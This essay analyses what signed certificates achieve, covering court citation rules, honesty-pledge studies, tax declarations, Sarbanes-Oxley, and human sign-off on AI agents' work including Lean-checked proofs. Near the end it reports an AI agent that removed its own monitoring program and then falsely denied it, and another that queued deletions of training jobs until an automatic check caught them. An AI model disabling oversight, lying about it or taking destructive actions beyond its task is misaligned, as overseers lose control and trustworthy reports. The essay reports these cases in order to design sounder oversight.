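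A signer who expects to submit again has more to lose, which largely explains why the kernel's maintainers can rely on people they know. Scientists also submit to the same journals for decades, yet very few disclose AI use. An editor who never discovers the omission can't hold it against the author's next paper, whereas the kernel's public history keeps a bad patch attached to its author's name.

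Penalties also have to follow when someone finds an error. Canadian courts and tribunals imposed no penalty in about a third of the decisions that Macintosh Zheng reviewed, so a careless lawyer there could reasonably hope to escape one. But American judges have publicly fined lawyers since 2023, and the number of recorded fakes kept rising until early 2026. The fines may have been too small, or chatbot use may have spread faster than the fines could deter misuse.

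When everyone must make the statement, as with Ontario's certificate but not the Federal Court's declaration, a missing one is noticeable. But someone has to act on the omission, and in *RSR Road Surface Recycling* apparently nobody did at first. Every kernel contributor must also sign off, but the sign-off covers only the right to submit the code, so it doesn't stop bugs.

Of the four, a test that the reader actually runs and a penalty for failing it seem indispensable. A returning signer makes the penalty heavier, and a universal duty makes one kind of violation easier to spot, but neither has much effect alone.

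### Whether signing makes people more honest

A certificate could work without any of this if signing made people more honest. For several years, the evidence for this seemed good. In 2012 Lisa Shu and four co-authors reported that people lied less when they signed an honesty statement at the top of a form instead of the bottom. They ran two laboratory experiments with 161 people and a field experiment with 13,488 customers of a car insurer. Customers who signed at the top reported driving about 26,100 miles since their previous form, compared with 23,700 for those who signed at the bottom. Insurers usually charge more for more driving, so the customers who signed at the top appeared more honest.

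Kristal, Whillans and colleagues (2020), in *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty*, tested the idea in six new studies with 5,794 people. All five original authors took part. One study repeated the first laboratory experiment with 1,235 participants instead of 101, and none of the six found that signing first helped. The team also reported that, before the field experiment began, the two groups' odometer readings already differed by about 15,000 miles on average, which random assignment would almost never produce among so many people. Data Colada, a blog that investigates doubtful research, then examined those data, and the journal retracted the 2012 paper.

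This episode is limited evidence about certificates because both papers mainly compared two places to sign. Kristal and colleagues make no claim about whether signing is better than not signing.

Experiments on that second question have produced conflicting results. Cagala, Glogowsky and colleagues (2024), in *Commitment requests do not affect truth-telling in laboratory and online experiments*, studied almost 700 people. In the laboratory version, a computer drew a number from one to six for each participant, who earned five euros for reporting a five. Beforehand, some signed a declaration about ethical behaviour, others signed one that threatened exclusion from future experiments, and a control group signed nothing. About a third cheated whether or not they had signed.

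*Detecting and Preventing Cheating in Exams* (Cagala, Glogowsky and Rincke, 2024) found that signing an honesty declaration doubled cheating in university exams, apparently because it weakened the norm of honesty among students. Close monitoring eliminated cheating.

The largest trial was more encouraging. In *I Solemnly Swear I'm Up To Good*, Zickfeld, Scigala and colleagues had 21,506 people in Britain and the United States play a tax game for real money. Ten of the 21 oaths significantly raised honest reporting, by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and the best nearly halved evasion. Experts failed to predict which oaths would work best, so a judge or editor who drafts a certificate by instinct probably can't either. *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty*, which reports another series of experiments, found a much smaller effect than earlier reviews had suggested, and in one experiment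 the oath increased dishonesty.

The effort of making the pledge may account for some of the disagreement. In four studies reported in *Honesty pledges*, Peer, Mazar and colleagues (2023) paid more than 5,000 people for each puzzle they said they had solved. Pledges that participants only had to read and accept mostly made no difference. Copying out the text often reduced false claims, and the effect lasted longer, though it faded unless people repeated the pledge. This evidence suggests that tapping "No" on an upload form should do less to prevent false statements than filling in Magistrate Judge Starnella's table, where the filer enters every citation and its source, and that the tap should do very little.

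These results apply only partly to AI certificates. The participants knew which number they had drawn or whether they had solved the puzzle, so the experiments measured lying. They are therefore most relevant to disclosure of AI use, where the signer also knows the truth. A lawyer who files a fabricated citation usually doesn't know that it is fake. When LoDuca first signed in *Mata*, an oath to be honest would not have helped unless it had also led him to look up the cases. The timing also differs, since an oath comes before the task and most certificates come after it, when a deadline may be near. Judge Starr's later certificate, which lawyers signed on entering a case, is an exception.

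### A declaration on British tax returns

A British trial is more relevant to carelessness. HMRC (2019), the country's tax authority, ran a 12-month randomised trial of a declaration on the online form for value added tax, a sales tax that businesses collect. Filers had to confirm that their calculations were honest and accurate before entering any figures. HMRC reported more than £200 million in extra revenue from 1.5 million businesses, or about £133 each. The declaration cost £8,000 to introduce.

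That would be a remarkable return, but HMRC's slides give no margin of error or method for calculating the revenue. HMRC was also refining the design with Dan Ariely, who co-wrote the retracted 2012 paper. Other field trials have had mixed results. Peer and colleagues describe an American trial in which a promise at the top of a form led government vendors to report more sales (a median of $445 more), and one in Guatemala in which a pledge on tax returns had no effect.

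Williams and Crossfield (2021), in *Upfront Honesty Declaration*, looked at why the British declaration might work. They interviewed 20 business filers and tracked their eye movements as they used the form. Filers tended to skim past the declaration until they found they couldn't continue without ticking it. This interruption, more than the wording, led some to check their figures again. It most affected owners of small and mid-sized firms who left the details to others. Finance professionals had already checked their figures and changed little about what they did.

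Filers who copied their figures from accounting software were less likely to check them than those who used pen and paper, because they trusted the software. People who trust a chatbot's citations are in a similar position. An unfamiliar certificate might interrupt them too, but a lawyer who pastes the same paragraph into every brief will soon stop noticing it. HMRC planned to study how the effect wears off among businesses that file monthly, quarterly or annually. The differences between groups come from only 20 interviews, so they are tentative and need testing on a larger sample.

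### Executives' certificates under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which the United States passed in 2002 after several accounting scandals, provides a longer record of certificates with serious consequences. Under section 302, a company's chief executive and chief financial officer must certify that its reports contain no material misstatements. Section 404 requires a separate report on whether the company's internal controls (its procedures for preventing errors and fraud) are effective. Larger companies must also have an auditor assess those controls.

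Just before the act, regulators had ordered the top executives of 947 large companies to certify their accounts, most of them by August 14, 2002. If investors had learned something from the signatures, share prices should have moved. Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem studied 688 of the companies in *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* and found no price reaction, whether or not the companies certified. Nearly all of them did, and investors already knew that most of the others were in trouble.

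Banks may be an exception. Hirtle (2003), in *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs*, found that the shares of 42 banking companies rose by 0.3% to 0.6% more than expected on the day they certified. The gains were related to features that make a bank harder for outsiders to assess. A judge can't see how a lawyer prepared a brief either, so the lawyer's signature could in principle be informative too. But the share prices show what investors believed, not whether any executive checked the accounts more carefully.

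The reports on internal controls allow a more direct test. *How Effective is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?* (Rice and Weber, 2011) examines companies that later had to correct their accounts and that had weak controls at the time of the errors. Only 32.4% had reported the weakness when they should have. The rest had stated that their controls were effective. The sample leaves out companies whose weak controls never led to a correction, so the rate for all companies could differ.

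Companies that admitted weaknesses were still punished. Rice, Weber and Biyu Wu later compared 134 companies that had reported weaknesses before correcting their accounts with 525 that had not. According to the American Accounting Association's *Now further reason for doubt about SOX 404*, the companies that had reported weaknesses were 5 to 10% more likely to face class actions, and their top managers were 15 to 26% more likely to leave. The researchers suggest that after admitting a problem, managers could no longer claim they hadn't known about it. Authors and lawyers who hesitate to disclose AI use fear similar consequences.

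Still, the act seems to have done some good. *SOX after Ten Years* (Coates and Srinivasan, 2014) reviewed more than 120 studies and found that financial reporting had improved, though most of the studies couldn't show that the act was the cause. The best evidence comes from section 404, because regulators delayed it for companies with a market value below $75 million. In 2004, companies just above that line reported their earnings more cautiously than companies just below it. The section brought in outside auditors, so the gain can't be credited to signatures alone. Section 404 was also expensive for small companies, whose share prices rose when regulators extended the delay.

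In testimony to Congress, Cunningham (2025) complained that the act "too often prioritizes process over performance" and argued that executives' certificates should carry more weight than "audit boilerplate". That would save money, but the best evidence of a benefit comes from section 404, the part of the act that Cunningham most wants Congress to reassess.

Certificates are well suited to executives, who have staff to check the figures, sign every quarter, and can lose their careers. Someone suing a landlord without a lawyer has no such staff, regular practice or career at stake. But it is much easier to prove that a certificate about citations in a court filing is false, because people can disagree about whether a company's controls are effective but not about whether a case exists.

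### What certificates cost and what they still achieve

Careful people bear most of the paperwork because they take it seriously. Suppose 1,000 filings each need a certificate that takes five minutes, or about 83 hours in total. If each filing with a fabricated citation wastes ten hours of an opponent's and a judge's time, the rule saves time only if it prevents at least nine such filings. If only ten of the 1,000 would have been bad without the rule, it has to prevent nearly all of them. A certificate that takes 30 seconds to paste in saves time overall if it prevents just one. This example uses invented figures and ignores the harm to a client whose case fails, but it suggests that certificates should be short.

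Rules that ask about AI use can also discourage people from using a helpful tool. People who can't afford a lawyer or don't write fluent English have the most to lose, because AI often helps them the most. Ontario's certificate avoids this problem because it is required whether or not someone used AI.

A verification certificate can burden the same people for another reason. A tenant who struggles to read a judgment can't honestly certify that it supports his argument, so he can either sign anyway or give up the point. The form may also confuse him. In Williams and Crossfield's interviews, less confident filers thought the declaration implied that they had done something wrong, and some didn't realise they had to tick it. In Judge Berger's court, a party can lose its motion if the certificate is missing. Most people can complete a certificate that requires them only to confirm that each case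 exists and say where they found it.

Readers may also be less careful when they see a signature. Nobody has tested this on judges, but any investors who relied on the reports from the companies Rice and Weber studied had reason to regret it, because about two-thirds of those reports were wrong when a warning would have been useful.

A certificate still has two benefits even if few people comply. It warns everyone who reads it, and it makes punishment easier to justify. Experience with section 404 suggests that the second effect is real, but there it made punishing candid companies easier to justify, because they had put an admission on record. A certificate of checking avoids that injustice because an honest signer has nothing to admit.

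A short certificate is probably worth the small burden it imposes if everyone signs it and it covers one fact that the reader's software then looks up. Disclosure of AI use is much harder to justify as a filter, because it mainly burdens people who answer truthfully, though viewers of realistic video may be owed that disclosure anyway.

### A study that could isolate the effect

None of the cases in the table can show what its rule achieved, because AI models, penalties and publicity were all changing at the same time. Courts also tend to act after a bad run, as Judge Wang did, and results often improve after a bad run even if nobody does anything. If a rule prompts opponents to look harder for fakes, they will find more, and the higher count of known errors will make a successful rule look like a failure.

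A good study would start with a random sample of filings, whether or not anyone had complained about them. A program would look up every citation, and researchers who didn't know the court or the date would examine the ones it flagged. The researchers could then compare courts that adopted certificates at different times. Suppose the share of filings with an invented case fell from 2% to 1% in courts with a new rule, and from 2% to 1.5% over the same months in courts without one. The researchers would attribute half a percentage point of the drop to the rule and the rest to better models or wider awareness.

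Many federal trial courts assign cases to judges largely at random, which allows another comparison. Researchers could compare how filings changed after one judge issued a certification order with how they changed over the same period for colleagues who issued none. As in Colorado, lawyers who appear before both would narrow the measured difference, making the order look less effective than it was.

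The most convincing design would follow HMRC and randomise what filers see in the filing portal. The court would assign each filer to a group once, rather than for each document. One group would see the ordinary form, a second would see a warning that AI invents cases, and a third would have to sign a certificate. A fourth would sign the certificate and be told that a program will look up every citation. All four groups would have the same legal duties, so nobody would be allowed to file fake citations. If a certificate cut the share of bad filings from 1% to 0.5%, the study would need roughly 4,700 filers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Researchers should also record how long filers took and how many filers without lawyers gave up.

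If the second and third groups did equally well, any improvement would be due to the warning, and courts could drop the signature. If only the fourth group improved, courts should spend their effort on the lookup. Florida's lower courts could run part of this trial now, because they are no longer allowed to require certificates but may still show some filers a warning.

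## What a signature can mean when an AI agent did the work

A lawyer can read a whole brief before signing it, even if a chatbot wrote every word. Such a full review is no longer possible when an AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks on its own, produces work all day and a person only releases it.

Suppose an agent writes 200 short reports a day and each takes 15 minutes to check. Checking them all would take 50 hours. A signer who does nothing else for eight hours can check 32, or 16%. If she signs all 200, she either leaves 168 unread or spends less than two and a half minutes on each. If one report in ten contains a serious error and she checks 32 perfectly, she will catch about three of the day's 20 faulty reports and sign the other 17.

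A heavier penalty can't solve this. In the earlier model, raising the penalty S can persuade a self-interested signer to spend $300 on a check, but no penalty can make someone do 50 hours of checking in an eight-hour day. The signer can only refuse most of the reports, demand more pay for the risk, or sign unchecked reports and hope they're right. Naito uses Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for people in this position, who take the blame for a system they don't really control.

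### How approval becomes a habit

Programmers who work with agents already approve many small actions a day. Claude Code, for example, used to ask users by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so this rate alone doesn't show carelessness. The company therefore had a research vendor pay 1,053 testers to do programming work, and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more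 requests.

The study supports a product that Anthropic was launching. The testers were also working on a mock project, so they had less to lose than a developer whose own database is at risk. But low stakes don't easily explain the fall from 17% to 5%, because the stakes were the same throughout.

The product, auto mode, is an automatic check that blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands it let through, so adding their refusals would have raised the share blocked to just 89.6%. Naito objects to this kind of solution because a fallible program's verdicts also need verifying. But a company can measure the program's error rate on known cases, as Anthropic did, without rechecking every verdict. That rate may not hold for other kinds of work, and Anthropic still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

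*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists fatigue as one of several ways that human review weakens. Reviewers also come to trust the agent and stop forming their own view of the task, and in time they may lose the skills they need to judge it. The signature looks the same whether or not the review was careful, so outsiders can't see the problem until something goes wrong.

Lack of time has a similar effect on trained reviewers. Naito cites a study of patent examiners, who get fewer hours for each application once they are promoted. After a promotion, they searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less often valid.

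A better agent doesn't necessarily make the signer's job easier, because people are more likely to miss errors when errors are rare. A company may also respond to better quality by producing more reports. If an agent's error rate halves while its output triples, the number of faulty reports rises by half.

### Caps, samples and liability

One remedy is to limit how much a person may sign for. At 15 minutes a report, the signer's limit would be 32 in an eight-hour day. A court or journal could enforce a rough version by having a program count certificates, without reading any of the work, since someone who certifies 200 fifteen-minute checks in a day must have signed some false certificates.

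A cap doesn't ensure that anyone examines the 32 reports, and a company can evade it by spreading the signatures among employees who check nothing. It also creates a backlog of 168 reports a day, so the company must slow the agent down, hire six more signers or discard most of the output. Naito sees this as an advantage, because the company has to choose how to handle the overload in a way that people can see and argue about, instead of letting quality decline unnoticed. He suggests setting the limit below the workload at which reviewers' error rates begin to rise.

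The signer can also check a random sample and certify only what it shows. Suppose she picks 32 of the 200 reports at random after the agent has finished for the day, checks them properly and finds nothing wrong. If 17 or more of the 200 were faulty, she would get a clean sample less than 5% of the time. So she can state with 95% confidence that at most 16 reports, or 8%, are faulty. If she does the same for 20 working days and still finds nothing, the limit falls to 17 of 4,000 reports, or about 0.4%.

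Unlike 200 separate signatures, this statement honestly describes what she did. It needs a rule for samples that contain errors, such as holding back the whole day's reports. Its limit is correct only if she notices every error in the reports she reads, and it roughly doubles if she notices only half. Her employer can measure the share she notices by slipping known errors into the sample, a test Naito recommends for reviewers generally.

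Sampling works badly when a single error can do great harm. A report that could bankrupt a client has an 84% chance of being left out of the sample. Sampling also doesn't help a judge or editor who still has to read every item. Naito would not let one certification cover several submissions to an overloaded institution, because a submitter could then add more with almost no extra effort.

The company that runs the agent could instead be liable for the harm the agent's errors cause. The company decides how many reports the agent writes and how many people check them, and the signer usually controls neither. Suppose each faulty report does $2,000 of harm, and victims trace half of the faulty reports to the company and recover their losses. With 20 faulty reports a day, the company expects to pay $20,000 a day. Fifty hours of checking at $100 an hour costs $5,000, so it will hire checkers.

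If a better agent makes errors in only 2% of reports, the day's four faulty reports do $8,000 of harm and the company expects to pay $4,000. It will then no longer check every report, although a full check still prevents more harm than it costs. Courts could correct this by awarding double damages to make up for untraced errors. Liability will still fail if the company has no money, or if each victim loses too little to sue, such as ten minutes spent reading a worthless report.

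OpenAI accepted responsibility for a set of AI-generated proofs in August 2026, after experts accused it of research misconduct over them. "We take responsibility for the correctness of these results," a spokesperson said, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026). This made the company the signer, although it named no penalty for errors beyond damage to its reputation.

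Liability seems the best starting point because a company that expects to pay for errors has reason to find the cheapest way to prevent them, and it will often choose sampling. A cap is worth adding where one error can do serious harm or where the output goes to an overloaded reader.

### Agents' statements, identifiers and logs

An agent may answer falsely if asked whether it did the work properly, though asking would take even less effort. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that an agent had removed a monitoring program and then "falsely claimed to the user that it had not removed the monitor", as quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

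An agent has no licence, savings or career to lose, so it risks no more by making a false statement than a true one. By Spence's test, its statement therefore can't be used to tell good work from bad. This is a practical reason, besides the legal one, for the Linux kernel's ban on sign-offs by agents. An agent's report is still useful as a list of claims to check. If the agent reports that all 40 tests pass, the signer can run them again.

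Several proposals would record what agents do without relying on the agents' own reports. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for "traceable identity", so that people can tell which agent did what, for whom and with what permission. Each agent would have a unique identifier and credentials that expire, cover only certain tasks and can't be transferred to another agent. The company using the agent would renew the credentials when the underlying model changed.

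Agents need credentials that identify them, partly because the same instruction can lead to different actions each time, so nobody can recognise an agent by its behaviour. *AI Identity* (2026) describes credentials that also tie the agent to the person or organisation that owns it.

*Right to History* (2026) argues that developers have built tools to restrict agents but not to prove what the agents did. For example, some tools pause for a person's approval but leave no record of it that an outsider can verify. The paper proposes logs of an agent's actions that anyone can check for later changes.

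*How to Count AIs* (2026) connects such records to liability. Agents would act through a legal entity called an "A-corp", which signs each action with a cryptographic key. If an agent broke into a network, investigators could trace the chain of keys to the A-corp and the human behind it.

Identifiers raise the detection probability d only by making errors easier to trace. Suppose readers notice half of all serious errors but can trace only 40% of those, so that d is 20%. With a $10,000 penalty and a 10% error rate, the expected penalty for skipping a check is $200, so a self-interested signer won't pay $300 for one. If identifiers made every noticed error traceable, d would rise to 50% and the expected penalty to $500, so the signer would pay for the check. Identifiers can't raise d any further, because readers don't notice the other half of the errors.

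A signed log can't show that the work is right. It may prove that a particular company's agent wrote a report at 10:14, but the report can still be wrong. The record of an action may also be false, because a signature proves only that someone with the key signed the entry.

Logs are better evidence that a signer didn't review the work than that she did. If she opened each of 200 reports for four seconds, she didn't check them, even if she certified that she did. A longer time doesn't prove that she checked them, since she may have left each report open without reading it.

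### What a proof checker can replace

Mathematicians don't always have to rely on the signer's word, because a computer can check a proof step by step. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 AI-written manuscripts on 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on.

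Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that about 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but the three withdrawn ones did not. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, describes Lean as a programming language and proof assistant for writing precise definitions, statements and proofs. Its core program, the kernel, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the definitions, axioms and earlier results, so it would have rejected an argument that depended on a wrong sign.

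The kernel can't check whether the formal statement matches the paper's claim. Xena, a blog about Lean, gives the example of a short definition that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. But Lean's natural numbers include zero, so the definition also covers a = b = c = 0, which is a solution. Lean accepts the definition as a well-formed statement even though it is false.

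A false statement can't be proved in Lean, so this kind of mistake would come to light. A statement that is true but weaker than the paper's theorem is harder to catch, because Lean will accept its proof. In about 38 (13%) of the 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. Paper 194, for example, is about Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that has been open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never said that the code covered every main theorem, but a reader who saw only "checked in Lean" could easily think it did.

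Comparing the two statements is usually easy for a mathematician who knows Lean, but sometimes it takes a lot of reading. The company Axiom has formally proved the classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The definitions that its statement relies on are in about 5,600 lines of AI-generated code, and Xena's author had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked all the crucial ones. He considers the proof itself the best evidence that the definitions are right, presumably because a wrong one would probably have made the theorem false and impossible to prove.

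Until someone other than the submitter runs the checker, "checked in Lean" is still just the submitter's attestation. When Anthropic asked Xena's author to look at its 13 million lines of code proving Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He declined to vouch for the proof until he could see it compile, and Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He ran the code in isolation because AI-generated code could in theory delete his files.

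Lean has had a soundness bug, a flaw that can let a checker accept an invalid proof. Relying on Lean is still much less risky than trusting hundreds of separate authors, because fixing a bug in the checker protects every proof checked afterwards.

### What human reviewers found

OpenAI had announced ten other AI-generated results on August 1, with Lean proofs of the main ones. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) examined 18 assessments of these results, each covering one chapter of OpenAI's manuscript. It found no confirmed error of substance in any main result. But some reviewers had checked more deeply than others, and three of the ten chapters had only one assessment.

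The biggest reservation concerned Chapter 8, on an inequality about the volume of geometric shapes. One reviewer asked for minor changes, but another wanted major ones because the written proof skipped too many steps for anyone to verify it independently. Lean has checked a proof of the formal statement, so the doubt concerns the written argument, which mathematicians need to understand why the result holds.

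In Chapter 6, the error was on the human side. An early audit reported that a condition in the proof was reversed. The software that extracted the text from the PDF had dropped a bar over one symbol, which changed the probability of failure into the probability of success. The reviewers' objection was reasonable for the altered formula, but they withdrew the objection because that formula wasn't in the manuscript.

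Sienicki and Sienicki organised the review project, took part in the Chapter 6 audit and used AI to help write their article. They disclose all of this, but their involvement makes their conclusion weaker as outside confirmation. Later research provides some independent support. For Chapter 7, which concerns problems that computers can't solve efficiently even approximately, another researcher reported a stronger theorem that implies OpenAI's result if the two papers use the same definitions and assumptions.

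The audit separates the statement checked in Lean, the theorem in the paper and the achievement the company advertises. Only people can compare these, and Lean can't determine who deserves credit. In Chapter 5, reviewers accepted the mathematics but wanted a clearer distinction between its new constructions and the established methods behind them.

A person who releases an AI-written Lean proof could sign a narrow statement: "I have read the formal statement and its definitions, and they match the main theorem in this paper." A reader who knows Lean can check this, often in much less time than it takes to follow the proof. The signer would not have to vouch for hundreds of steps that neither the signer nor the reader may understand.

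### Which attestation suits which work

Most of what agents produce is harder to test than a formal proof. The table goes from work that a computer can largely check to actions that cannot be undone.

| Agent output | How to test it | Cost of testing | Suitable attestation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof with Lean code | Run the checker, then compare the formal statement with the paper | Computer time, plus minutes to days of reading | Certificate that the two statements match |
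| Citations | Look up each source, then read it | Seconds to look up, longer to read | Certificate from every submitter, with a link to each source |
| Code and bug reports | Run tests or a reproducer | Low for whatever the tests cover | Tests submitted with the work, and a signer for the rest |
| Routine reports in large numbers | Check a random sample | Moderate | A stated error limit, backed by the company's liability |
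| Legal arguments and scientific experiments | An expert studies or repeats the work | High | A personal certificate, with a cap on how many one person may sign |
| Actions that nobody can undo | Check before the agent acts | Low for an automatic check, higher for a person | Approval by a named person for the few riskiest, with a signed log |

Some work belongs in more than one row. A brief, for example, contains both citations and legal argument. If a program has already looked up the citations, the signer should certify only what the program couldn't test.

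Tests cover only the situations that someone thought of. If the agent wrote both the code and the tests, it may have missed the same problem in both. A maintainer can reduce this risk by adding a few tests that the agent hasn't seen.

Experiments are harder to certify because a correct calculation can rest on a bad model. Sienicki and Sienicki note that formal deduction usually can't settle whether a scientific claim is valid, and that in biology much depends on whether the claim fits what researchers observe. Readers can at least use a log to see which experiments the agent ran and which results it left out. Authors may hesitate to supply one because some AI reviewers give lower ratings to papers that disclose agent-run experiments.

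Celik and Al-Hashimi suggest concentrating human checks at "decision gates", points where the next stage of a project depends on particular claims. Each important claim would have a named reviewer with the right expertise. Before the project continued, the person in charge would have to resolve any remaining doubts or explicitly accept them. A signature could then honestly mean "I know this part is unchecked and I accept the risk". This works only if the risk falls on the signer's own project, so a lawyer can't accept it on behalf of a judge.

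People may also pay more attention to each decision when they have fewer to make. Anthropic found that Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans the agent showed them before starting work, compared with 3% of its requests to take a single action. A plan gives users more to disagree with, so the gap doesn't reflect attention alone.

Some actions need a check when they happen, however good the plan was. In one of Anthropic's long-running sessions, an agent tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 groups of running programs and queued deletions that would have stopped training jobs on hundreds of chips. An automatic check flagged the commands before they ran. A person could also catch such commands if approval requests were rare, but someone who has already approved fifty harmless requests that day will probably approve this one too.
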